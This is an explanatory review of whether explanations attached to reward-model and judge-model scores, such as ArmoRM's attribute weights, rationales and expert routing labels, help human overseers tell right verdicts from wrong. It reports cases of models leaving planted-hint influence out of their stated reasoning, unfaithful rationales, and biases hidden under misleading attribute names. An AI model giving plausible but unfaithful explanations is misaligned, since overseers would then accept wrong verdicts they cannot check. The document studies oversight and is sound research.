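# Do the explanations that come with a model's score help or mislead the people overseeing it?

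## What comes with a score, and two ways it can fail

Companies that build language models need to grade far more answers than people can read, so they use other models for most of the grading. A *scoring model* is any model that grades or ranks outputs. One common kind, the *reward model*, gives each answer a numerical score. Developers train it on human preferences, usually pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's answers. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards for training, writes a reward model as a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and an answer y. In the usual design, a pretrained language model processes the prompt and answer together, and a last linear layer turns its final internal state into the score.

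A *judge model* is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers in words. The names overlap in practice. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies judge models as "generative reward models" and also describes hybrids that write a critique alongside a number. In either case, the *verdict* is the final decision (a grade, or which of two answers is better).

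A score alone gives the person who must act on it very little to check. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes reward models that return a single score for not explicitly explaining why one answer beat another. Many scoring models therefore return more than a score. A *side output* is anything that comes with the score and that the designers present as explaining it. It can fail by misrepresenting how the model arrived at the score, or by leading the *overseer*, the person who has to accept or reject the verdict, to accept wrong verdicts or reject right ones. Either failure can happen without the other.

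### Where people come in

During training, a reward model scores thousands of answers, and the model being trained drifts towards whatever scores well, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Developers who want to catch this early read samples of scored answers. Chua and Evans (2025) give an example of what they might find in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They prompted GPT-4o to assign rewards, and it gave higher scores to answers that left out the influence of a planted hint than to answers that mentioned it. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they had no access to the reward models that companies use.

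Evaluations of finished models also use scoring models. In Petri, an open-source tool for safety audits, one model converses with the model under test and a judge model grades the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation, the judge can score 38 behaviours, including unprompted flattery of the user, from 1 to 10, and it justifies each score in writing by citing particular messages. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers use the scores to find the most concerning transcripts, and they have the judge's reasons in front of them as they read.

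Sometimes people audit the judge itself. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents a platform for brain-imaging analysis, reports that reviewers checked a random fifth of its judges' verdicts by hand. They confirmed 261 of 272 and differed by one step in severity on the other 11. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, annotators graded 450 answers blind, half of which the judge had marked correct and half incorrect. They disagreed with the judge on 31, failing 22 answers it had passed and passing 9 it had failed.

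A third job is settling doubtful cases. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) describes a system for marking student work in which the model's high-confidence grades are accepted without review and a person checks the rest. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes something similar for research studies, where a judge model rates everything and people rate a subsample, drawn more heavily from cases where the judge's ratings are hard to predict. A confidence cut-off misses the errors that a judge makes with high confidence. In tests reported in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), between 25% and 41% of GPT-6's mistaken preferences came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a cut-off at 0.9 would have kept them from any human reviewer. If confidence tracks accuracy at all, the judge is also wrong more often on the cases that do reach a person than its overall record suggests.

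### One answer with three side outputs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. The chatbot answers that they keep for about a week and adds two paragraphs on how to boil them. An imaginary scoring model might return this:

| Quality | Attribute score | Gating weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
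| Brevity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | | | **0.79** |

The score comes with a sentence or two of explanation, such as "The storage time is correct, and the cooking advice is sound but nobody asked for it."

An *attribute score* is a score for one named quality. A *gating weight*, which some papers call a routing weight, is a number the model computes from the prompt to set how much one component score counts in the total. For a bedtime story prompt, the same model might give accuracy a weight of 0.1 and helpfulness most of the rest. The prose is a *rationale*, the written reason a judge model gives for its verdict. Few real systems return all three. ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen attribute scores and a weight for each, returns only numbers, while judge models usually return prose, sometimes with scores.

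What a side output can reveal depends on where it arises. In the egg example, the weights and attribute scores are part of the calculation. The total is the sum of each weight times its score, so changing any of them changes the total. They are an exact record of the arithmetic, but that doesn't guarantee that the number under "accuracy" measures accuracy. It might respond to length or a confident tone. The weights can also mislead people comparing answers. Two answers to the same prompt share the same weights, so the gap between their totals is the sum of each weight times the *difference* in that attribute score. If another answer about eggs also scores 0.9 on accuracy, then accuracy has no effect on which answer scores higher, even though it has by far the largest weight.

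Attribute scores can also sit beside the calculation, meaning that the overall score isn't calculated from them. For example, someone may ask a judge model for an overall grade and, in the same reply, for grades on accuracy, helpfulness and brevity. No formula connects these to the overall grade, and one general impression may influence them all. Whether attribute scores are inside or beside the calculation depends on how the system was designed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes judging protocols in which they are inside, because the ranking is a weighted sum of the judge's own criterion scores.

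A rationale written after the verdict cannot have caused it. Some models write the rationale first. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, describes generative reward models as writing out a judgment before they commit to a preference. A rationale that comes first can shape the verdict, but it may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in language models by cutting their step-by-step reasoning short and asking for the answer anyway. On three of eight question sets, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems.

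Stated reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. Chua and Evans looked at cases where a planted hint about a professor's opinion changed a model's answer. An ordinary DeepSeek model described the hint's influence in 7% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering), did so in 59%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with several kinds of hint and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how responses are classified. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified one set of responses in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

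### Four properties that people run together

A side output is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the score, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader, faithful or not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many papers didn't specify which property was the goal, and urged researchers to evaluate the two separately. People also confuse these with two other properties. A side output may agree with good human reasons, meaning those a competent person would give for the same verdict. It may also be useful, meaning the overseer decides better with it than without it.

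It is easy to construct cases where a rationale has some of these qualities but not others. Suppose a judge model prefers the egg answer only because it came first in the pair, but writes that the storage time is correct. An expert would find that rationale plausible, and it agrees with good human reasons, but it is unfaithful, and swapping the order of the answers would flip the verdict. Now suppose the judge marks an answer down for using bullet points and says so. This rationale is faithful but gives a terrible reason, which makes it useful because the overseer can see at once that the verdict deserves a second look.

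An explanation can also be plausible without being well-founded. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The paper also points out that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches a human-written one, a practice that *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) had already described. A close match may indicate that the stated reasons are good, but it isn't evidence of what the model computed.

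An explanation can be useful without being faithful. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system works, but users still do better with them, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and appears only on wrong outputs. So good performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings don't show it either, because a person who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

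Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations of questionable faithfulness can still help people act, but also that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The difference is probably in the word "safely". The punctuation trick works only while punctuation happens to coincide with errors. It may stop working after the model is updated, and a user who believes the highlights are real reasons would have no way to notice. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help, but someone has to measure the help again for each model and task.

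### Accepting more, or telling right from wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, where one would have done better unaided. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. *Calibrated trust* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which is different from accepting more of them or fewer. Take an invented overseer who reviews 100 verdicts, 80 of them right, and sees only the scores:

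| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is right (80)** | 60 | 20 |
| **Verdict is wrong (20)** | 12 | 8 |

The 20 in the top row are correct verdicts the overseer rejected, which is under-reliance. The 12 in the bottom row are wrong verdicts the overseer accepted, and they count as over-reliance wherever the overseer alone would have decided correctly. The overseer makes 68 correct decisions, 60 acceptances and 8 rejections.

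The same overseer next receives either a persuasive rationale, which makes every verdict look better, or an informative one, which looks weaker when the verdict is wrong.

| What the overseer sees | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 60 | 12 | 72 | 68 |
| Persuasive rationale | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
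| Informative rationale | 63 | 9 | 72 | 74 |

Both rationales raise the number of correct decisions from 68 to 74 in 100. But with the persuasive rationale, the overseer accepts 90% of right verdicts and 90% of wrong ones, and so no longer tells them apart. Accuracy rose only because most verdicts were right, and an overseer who accepted every verdict without reading it would make 80 correct decisions. If the acceptance rates stayed the same in a set of doubtful cases where half the verdicts were wrong, the persuasive rationale would lower correct decisions from about 58 in 100 to 50, while the informative rationale would raise them to about 67.

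*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the persuasive pattern. In its experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. People who saw only the advice accepted it 67.8% of the time when it was correct, compared with 77.4% for those who saw the assessments and explanations. Rejection of wrong advice was lower with the explanations, at 35.4% compared with 43.8%, though that difference could be chance. Accuracy was higher with them, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%, but still below the AI's own 75%.

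Some researchers measure the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share *false trust*. In the invented counts, it is 17% with the score alone, 20% with the persuasive rationale and 12.5% with the informative one. They acknowledge that a person who rejects everything has no false trust but is useless as an overseer. Judging oversight therefore also requires the acceptance rate for right verdicts.

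Asking people how much they trust the system does not fill the gap. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define trust as psychological confidence and reliance as practical dependence, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Even an honest rating is usually a single figure for the whole system, whereas calibrated trust varies from one verdict to the next. A rise from 4 to 5 on a trust scale would fit either rationale.

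Overall agreement is no better as a measure. In the invented counts it stays at 72 when the informative rationale is added, so it shows none of the improvement. It also counts people who already held the model's view, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where someone starts with the correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches. This requires each person to answer before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found this two-step design in 20.

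Audits of judge models face the same difficulty. If reviewers see the verdict before they decide, their agreement reflects both the judge's accuracy and their own deference, and there is no way to tell how much of each. *LongDS-Bench* avoided this by keeping its annotators blind, but a blind audit can't show whether a rationale would have helped or misled them.

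## A reward model that shows nineteen attribute scores and their weights

ArmoRM calculates its score from the attribute scores and weights it shows, so they do affect the score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, presented it as an alternative to reward models that return only a number. Reward models often score longer answers higher regardless of quality. In the paper's main example, a model could show that a score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, and a developer who saw this bias could then make the model score on helpfulness alone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also hoped that people could check whether a reward model's decision process matches that of humans.

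### How ArmoRM calculates a score

Wang and colleagues started with Llama-3 8B, a language model that a team including four of them had already trained as an ordinary single-score reward model. They froze it, leaving its parameters unchanged from then on. Given a prompt x and an answer y, the model produces a long list of numbers, h(x, y), which is its internal state at the end of the answer.

Nineteen linear heads turn the list into attribute scores. Each head is a list of weights wᵢ, one for each number in h, and the attribute score is the weighted sum:

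rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y)

Wang and colleagues fitted the heads by least squares, so that each score came as close as possible to the ratings that people or AI models had given the same answers. The ratings came from eight datasets. In one of them, HelpSteer, 200 people in the United States had rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated truthfulness, honesty, instruction-following, overall quality and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the two kinds of helpfulness separate because the raters had followed different instructions. The remaining attributes include safety and five qualities of code. The ratings were all on different scales, so Wang and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

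Next comes a correction for verbosity. Most of the attribute scores rose strongly with the verbosity score, so adding them up would have favoured long-winded answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score, rᵥ, from each of them:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · rᵥ

They set each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers.

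Finally, a small neural network called the gate computes nineteen gating weights gᵢ(x) from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The total score is:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on pairs of answers from ten preference datasets, adjusting it until the preferred answer tended to get the higher total. They expected safety to get a large weight on dangerous prompts and a small one on maths problems, but the training didn't require this. It favoured whatever weights ranked the pairs correctly, even if a person would find them odd.

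### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it started from and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. It ranked first at release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with the same weights for every prompt, and the score fell to 84.9, with most of the loss in the two hardest categories. Letting the weights vary with the prompt therefore helps ArmoRM score the better answer higher.

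These tests all measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the weights would show a reader the real cause of a score or help an overseer catch more wrong verdicts. They based their claim that the model is interpretable on its design.

ArmoRM is wrong often enough that an overseer would have many errors to catch. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran it on two newer benchmarks where guessing would get 50%. It got 53.4% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one in subjects such as maths and coding, and 67.6% on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The errors in RM-Bench can be as small as "entanglement" in place of "superposition" in a sentence about Schrödinger's cat, and the wrong answer is sometimes longer or better formatted than the right one.

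### What decides between two answers

As in the earlier egg example, two answers to the same prompt share their gating weights. For answers A and B, the gap between the totals is therefore:

R(x, A) − R(x, B) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [r′ᵢ(x, A) − r′ᵢ(x, B)]

The weights alone cannot explain why A won, because they would be exactly the same if B had won.

The gating weights also conceal the penalty for verbosity. If one writes out the corrected scores and collects the verbosity terms, every other attribute keeps its weight gᵢ, while the verbosity score ends up with this coefficient:

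cᵥ = −Σ gᵢ(x) · λᵢ, summed over all attributes except verbosity

(The verbosity score's own term drops out here. The paper doesn't discuss this, but its correction rule implies it, because removing a score's correlation with itself requires subtracting the whole score.) Attributes that rise with verbosity have a positive λᵢ, so cᵥ is normally negative, which means ArmoRM penalizes verbosity even though no gating weight is below zero.

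The documentation for *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues) distinguishes the gate's output from the final coefficients, and its sample code converts the first into the second. However, the paper's diagram shows the gate directly outputting a coefficient of −0.2 for verbosity, which the gate cannot produce.

The invented numbers below show how far the weights can mislead. For the same question about eggs, the reward model compares a one-line answer with a longer one that adds cooking advice. In this example, the gate puts all its weight on three attributes, which keeps the sums short.

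| Attribute | Gating weight | λ | Score, short answer | Score, long answer | Final coefficient | Effect on the short answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.012 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.060 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.27 | +0.108 |
| **Total** | | | **0.666** | **0.630** | | **+0.036** |

The coefficient for verbosity is −(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5), or −0.27. The short answer wins by 0.036, entirely because it is less verbose. Correctness has by far the largest gating weight, but both correctness and helpfulness count slightly against the short answer. An overseer who saw only the gating weights would probably conclude that the short answer won because it was more correct.

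Percentages like those Wang and colleagues imagined would not help here. The short answer's total of 0.666 consists of 0.54 from correctness, 0.18 from helpfulness and −0.054 from verbosity, or 81%, 27% and −8%. But the long answer gets even more from correctness, 0.552. The percentages also depend on where each scale starts. Adding 0.1 to every correctness score would raise the share for correctness without changing any ranking.

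### Why the weights are hard to compare with each other

An attribute's effect on the total score depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary between answers. Suppose coherence has a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.1. If two answers typically differ by 0.02 in coherence and 0.2 in safety, the difference in coherence changes the total by 0.006 and the difference in safety changes it by 0.02, even though coherence has three times the weight.

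Putting all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. It gives the scales the same endpoints, but raters may use all of one scale and only a small part of another. The safety ratings, for instance, are all 0 or 1 because the original labels were true or false.

Least squares adds another distortion because the fitted scores vary less than the ratings they predict, and the worse the fit, the less they vary. If a head explains a quarter of the variance in its ratings, its scores on the training data have half the ratings' standard deviation. An attribute that the model predicts badly can therefore have a sizable weight but very little influence on the overall score.

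### Showing the contributions instead

A defender of ArmoRM could reply that these are all faults in the display, which a better display would fix. The last step of the calculation is a sum, and anyone who runs the model can get every term in it. The sample code checks that the coefficients times the scores equal the total to within 0.001. To compare two answers, a display could list all nineteen final coefficients, each multiplied by the difference between the answers' scores on that attribute. These products would add up exactly to the gap between the two total scores, so the list would be a faithful account of the last step. It would also show the verbosity penalty and allow for the different spreads.

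This is a good reply, but someone still has to choose which terms to list, and that choice can change the apparent reason one answer wins. The egg table uses the raw attribute scores. With the corrected scores, correctness is 0.86 for the short answer and 0.80 for the long one, and helpfulness is 0.50 for both. Multiplying the differences by the gating weights gives +0.036 for correctness and zero for helpfulness, so the short answer now appears to win entirely on correctness. Both lists add up exactly to the gap, so exactness can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. The raw version is probably the better one to show, because the raw scores are the ones that imitate actual ratings, and the penalty gets its own line.

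A shortened list causes other problems. The sample code prints only the three largest coefficients. In the documentation's example, the two positive ones account for 28% of the gate's total weight, and the other 72% is spread over attributes that the printout does not show as positive contributors.

### Whether the names fit the scores

The prompt in that same example asks for synonyms for "beautiful". The largest coefficient, 0.199, is for code complexity. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity at −0.109 and instruction-following at 0.079.

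A code-complexity score has no clear meaning for a list of synonyms. Each training answer had ratings only from its own dataset, and Wang and colleagues skipped the missing ones, so they fitted the head that produces this score only to answers about code. The head still outputs a number for any text, and that number may have helped the gate rank answers, but the name "code complexity" describes only the ratings the head was trained to predict.

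Other heads look better in the example. The answer came from HelpSteer's validation data, where people had rated it 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM's scores, converted to the same scale, were reasonably close at 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, though this is only one answer.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used ArmoRM's attribute scores to grade models they had trained to balance two qualities. Before that training, they generated answers to 400 prompts and compared the scores. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness and 0.91 with coherence, but only 0.10 with complexity. The heads for helpfulness and correctness therefore return almost the same information, at least when comparing answers to different prompts. This overlap may come from the human ratings, since the two qualities favoured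 different answers in only 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs where neither was tied. It could also involve a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Whatever the cause, weight can move between two nearly duplicate scores with little effect on the ranking, so a display could credit either correctness or helpfulness for practically the same verdict.

The scores that imitate GPT-4's ratings had a more serious problem. Many of the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, in some cases averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with a setting that discourages repetition, the answers were about half as long. Scores on the UltraFeedback attributes, which include truthfulness and honesty, rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed. Cutting repetition may have removed some false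 statements too, but a rise this large suggests that the "truthfulness" score was partly measuring repetition. If so, an overseer could see exactly how much "truthfulness" contributed to the total and still look for the wrong fault.

This weakens the promise about length in particular. ArmoRM doesn't measure length directly. It has only a verbosity score that imitates human ratings. Before the correction, a preference for long answers could enter through any attribute that rose with length, and the display would have shown it as helpfulness or correctness. The correction removes the part of that preference that follows the verbosity score on average across one dataset. The rest still appears under the names of other attributes.

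### What happens before the last step

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software tools for studying how reward models work inside. An ordinary reward model computes its final score as w · h, where h is the model's final hidden state and w is a fixed list of weights, or *direction*. The tools use this to measure what any layer of the model adds along that direction.

ArmoRM has no such fixed direction. Writing cᵢ(x) for the final coefficients, its score is:

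R(x, y) = w(x) · h(x, y), where w(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) · wᵢ

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model with a single direction. When the prompt changes, the weights change and so does the direction. Nadaf therefore warns that treating any one direction as the model's own "would be misleading". The experiment with fixed weights supports this warning. Fixing the weights gives ArmoRM the same direction for every prompt, and doing so lowered its RewardBench score from 89.0 to 84.9.

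For analyses that still need a single direction, Nadaf's software uses the plain average of the nineteen heads, which gives every attribute, including verbosity, a coefficient of 1/19, or about 0.05. In the synonyms example, the actual coefficient for verbosity was −0.109, so the average has the wrong sign. Someone who used the average to explain what ArmoRM rewards in general could report that the model rewards verbosity when it penalizes it.

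Nadaf also tested whether an exact breakdown of a score identifies the parts of the model that matter most. The breakdown shows how much each of 64 components contributes to the score. Nadaf replaced each component's output with its output for the worse answer and measured how far the score moved. For ArmoRM, the average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its output was −0.03, or practically none. In Skywork, the other reward model in the study, the last layers contributed most, but replacing the outputs of early layers had the biggest effects. Nadaf attributes this to the fact that later components can compensate for each other, whereas everything downstream depends on the early ones.

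This is thin evidence about ArmoRM, since it covers just three pairs of answers, uses the averaged direction, and concerns layers rather than attributes. Still, it illustrates why an exact sum is a limited explanation. The terms add up to the score, but a reader can't tell from them what would have happened if an earlier part of the calculation had gone differently.

Nadaf's software also includes small tests for bias, in which two answers have the same content but differ in style. ArmoRM scored confident answers above hedged ones, and answers with headings and bullet points above plain prose. Each comparison used only two pairs, far too few to establish a bias. If ArmoRM does prefer a confident tone, the display would not list that preference, because none of the nineteen attributes describes it. The extra points would appear under correctness, helpfulness or another attribute.

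### What people have built on it

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores as separate results for trained models. With equal weights on the training rewards, helpfulness rose from 55 to 79 out of 100, correctness from 55 to 77, and coherence from 63 to 81. The models may have improved on all three, but the heads that produce these scores agree closely, so the three increases are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

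Others ignore the attribute scores. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) praises ArmoRM's "interpretable reward signals" but uses only the total score to choose between candidate texts. The ready-made function in ArmoRM's documentation also returns only the total.

Newer reward models keep the separate heads but vary the design. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) adds a head for overall preference to the attribute heads, and all the heads share the same underlying model. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which grades research questions, also uses a frozen language model with a head for each quality, but its heads are small neural networks instead of weighted sums.

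*Multi-Head ProbeRM* makes the last step the easiest to read. It has five heads, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, which Wang, Wu and colleagues fitted to scores from 1 to 5 given by two AI models. The total is the plain average of the five, with no gate or verbosity correction, so a one-point difference in any attribute always changes it by 0.2. The larger version still scored higher than ArmoRM on both JudgeBench (65.3%) and RM-Bench (73.0%), though it also has a newer underlying model.

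Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether each score tracks the attribute it is named after, which the ArmoRM paper did not. They had a language model damage 200 good answers in five ways, one per attribute, and people checked and corrected the edits. In each of the five sets of damaged answers, the score for the damaged attribute fell the most on average. This is evidence that the heads distinguish the qualities they are named after, but the separation is poor in places. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.929 and the compliance score by 0.858, so an overseer who saw the low compliance score might look for a broken instruction that isn't there.

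The same test shows that attributes with equal weights can affect the total by different amounts. Damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by 0.153, and no other score fell by more, so the total fell by at most 0.153. Damaging clarity lowered the total by about 0.36 through the clarity and compliance scores alone. The clarity edits may have been more severe. But an overseer who knows that accuracy counts for a fifth of the total could easily assume that a factual error lowers the total as much as a muddled layout does, and in this test it lowered the total less than half as much.

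## Expert reward models: what routing weights leave out

The ratings behind ArmoRM's attribute scores are expensive to collect, and they limit the model to qualities that raters were asked about. Some newer reward models instead learn their components, called *experts*, from ordinary preference pairs. The experts replace ArmoRM's attribute heads, and a *router* replaces its gate. Training doesn't label the experts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

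### Naming an expert by its prompts

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that after ordinary training the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight and the experts behaved much alike, so there were few differences between them to name. The researchers therefore added three penalties to the training to produce a *sparse mixture of experts*. The first pushes the router to concentrate each prompt's weight on a few experts, the second stops it from using the same few for every prompt, and the third makes the experts differ in which answers they favour.

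They named each expert by asking a language model what the 20 prompts with the largest routing weights for that expert had in common. The labels included "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and "asks for personal advice or recommendations".

These labels carry information. In a five-expert model trained on Reddit questions, 84.8% of the prompts on which an expert had its largest weights came from the category assigned to it, such as cooking or fiction. Without the penalties, the figure was 60.8%. The team also trained a model on pairs where the better answer depends on which quality the user wants, such as clarity or creativity. They picked the expert whose top prompts most often specified a given quality and gave it all the weight. This corrected more than 60% of the verdicts the model got wrong when that expert was removed. Experts picked at random also changed many verdicts,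 but corrected fewer.

However, this kind of label describes questions, while an overseer needs to know what the expert rewards in an answer. The mathematics expert might favour correct solutions, long ones or neatly formatted ones, and its label would be the same in each case. Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge this. The router does not receive the answers as input, so its weights can show which questions an expert specializes in, but not how it scores the answers.

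Some labels don't even describe the prompts well. One expert's label was about software engineering and IT, yet across a sample of test prompts, a prompt's fit with the label had a correlation of −0.19 with the expert's routing weight.

A large routing weight doesn't show that an expert is competent. In one five-expert model, the expert with the most weight on academic questions picked the better answer to those questions 65.8% of the time, while the expert with the most weight on fiction questions scored 69.5% on the academic questions.

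Research on mixture-of-experts language models gives another reason for caution. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that each expert covered many unrelated narrow topics, so a single label rarely fits. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that texts on unrelated subjects can activate nearly the same experts in a model's deeper layers. The problem may be milder for the reward models here, because they compute one set of weights per prompt, while these language models choose experts at many layers for every word or part of a word.

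### Ranking pairs by contribution

In August 2026, much of the same team tested the practice of labelling experts by routing weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, compared it with a method they call Contribution-Contrast, or CoCo. For answers A and B to a prompt x, CoCo ranks pairs by the size of expert k's contribution to the gap between the totals:

cₖ = |πₖ(x) · [rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)]|

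Here πₖ(x) is the routing weight and rₖ is the expert's score. This is the absolute value of the product of weight and score difference that separates two answers in ArmoRM. For each expert, the team gave a language model the ten pairs with the largest values, marked the answer the expert favoured, and asked it to describe the pattern.

The labels now describe answers as well as questions. One is "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps." Another expert favours "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", and one in a different model favours "Generic, textbook-style exposition rather than direct answers to the prompt." An overseer would probably find the last two especially useful, because these are often bad reasons to prefer an answer.

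The main experiments used 20 experts on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. The team trained on two preference datasets, one of replies to Reddit posts and a broader collection called 700K. They also applied the three penalties to contributions instead of routing weights, which makes CoCo a method for training a model as well as interpreting one.

They then took the pairs that ranked highest for each expert, using cut-offs from 1% to 10% of the data, and measured four things:

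- **Agreement:** how often the expert and the whole model preferred the same answer.
- **Removal rate:** how often removing the expert changed the model's verdict.
- **Expert accuracy:** how often the expert preferred the answer that people had preferred.
- **Expert advantage:** the expert's accuracy minus the average accuracy of the other experts on the same pairs, in percentage points.

The Reddit results were:

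| Penalties applied to | Pairs ranked by | Agreement | Removal rate | Expert accuracy | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
| Contributions | Score difference alone | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% | 6.6 |
| Contributions | Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 |
| Routing weights | Routing weight | 57.6% | 1.3% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Routing weights | Contribution | 64.5% | 0.2% | 59.9% | 4.4 |

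The fourth row shows the original practice, which uses routing weights for both training and labels. The experts scored only slightly above the 50% agreement and 50% accuracy that coin flips would give. Someone who studied these pairs to learn what an expert does would mostly see verdicts that the expert didn't determine.

The last row shows that a better ranking doesn't fix a model trained this way. Agreement rises only to 64.5%, and the removal rate falls. Developers who already have such a model would therefore gain little from new labels unless they retrain it.

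Retraining with penalties on contributions can reduce accuracy. Averaged over five runs, the whole model's accuracy on Reddit was 68.6% with penalties on contributions and 70.4% with penalties on routing weights. On 700K, the figures were 83.6% and 84.4%. When the team repeated the Reddit experiment with a different underlying model, penalties on contributions gave slightly higher accuracy, at 71.8% compared with 71.2%, so the reduction may not occur with every model.

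### How much the ranking guarantees

The rise in agreement from 77.9% to 93.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's preference depends on the sign of the sum of 20 experts' contributions, and CoCo picks pairs in which one contribution is unusually large. If one expert contributes +0.5 to the gap and the other nineteen together rarely go below −0.5, that expert will nearly always agree with the model, whatever the expert responds to.

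The same selection also raises expert accuracy. If an expert agrees with the model on 93% of its top pairs, it is right on those pairs about as often as the model is. Those pairs are probably also easier than average, since the expert was right on 78.9% of them, while the whole model was right on 70.7% of all pairs.

High agreement proves little. When the team trained the model without any penalties, the experts became nearly identical and agreement rose to 99.8%, but removing an expert changed only 0.02% of verdicts.

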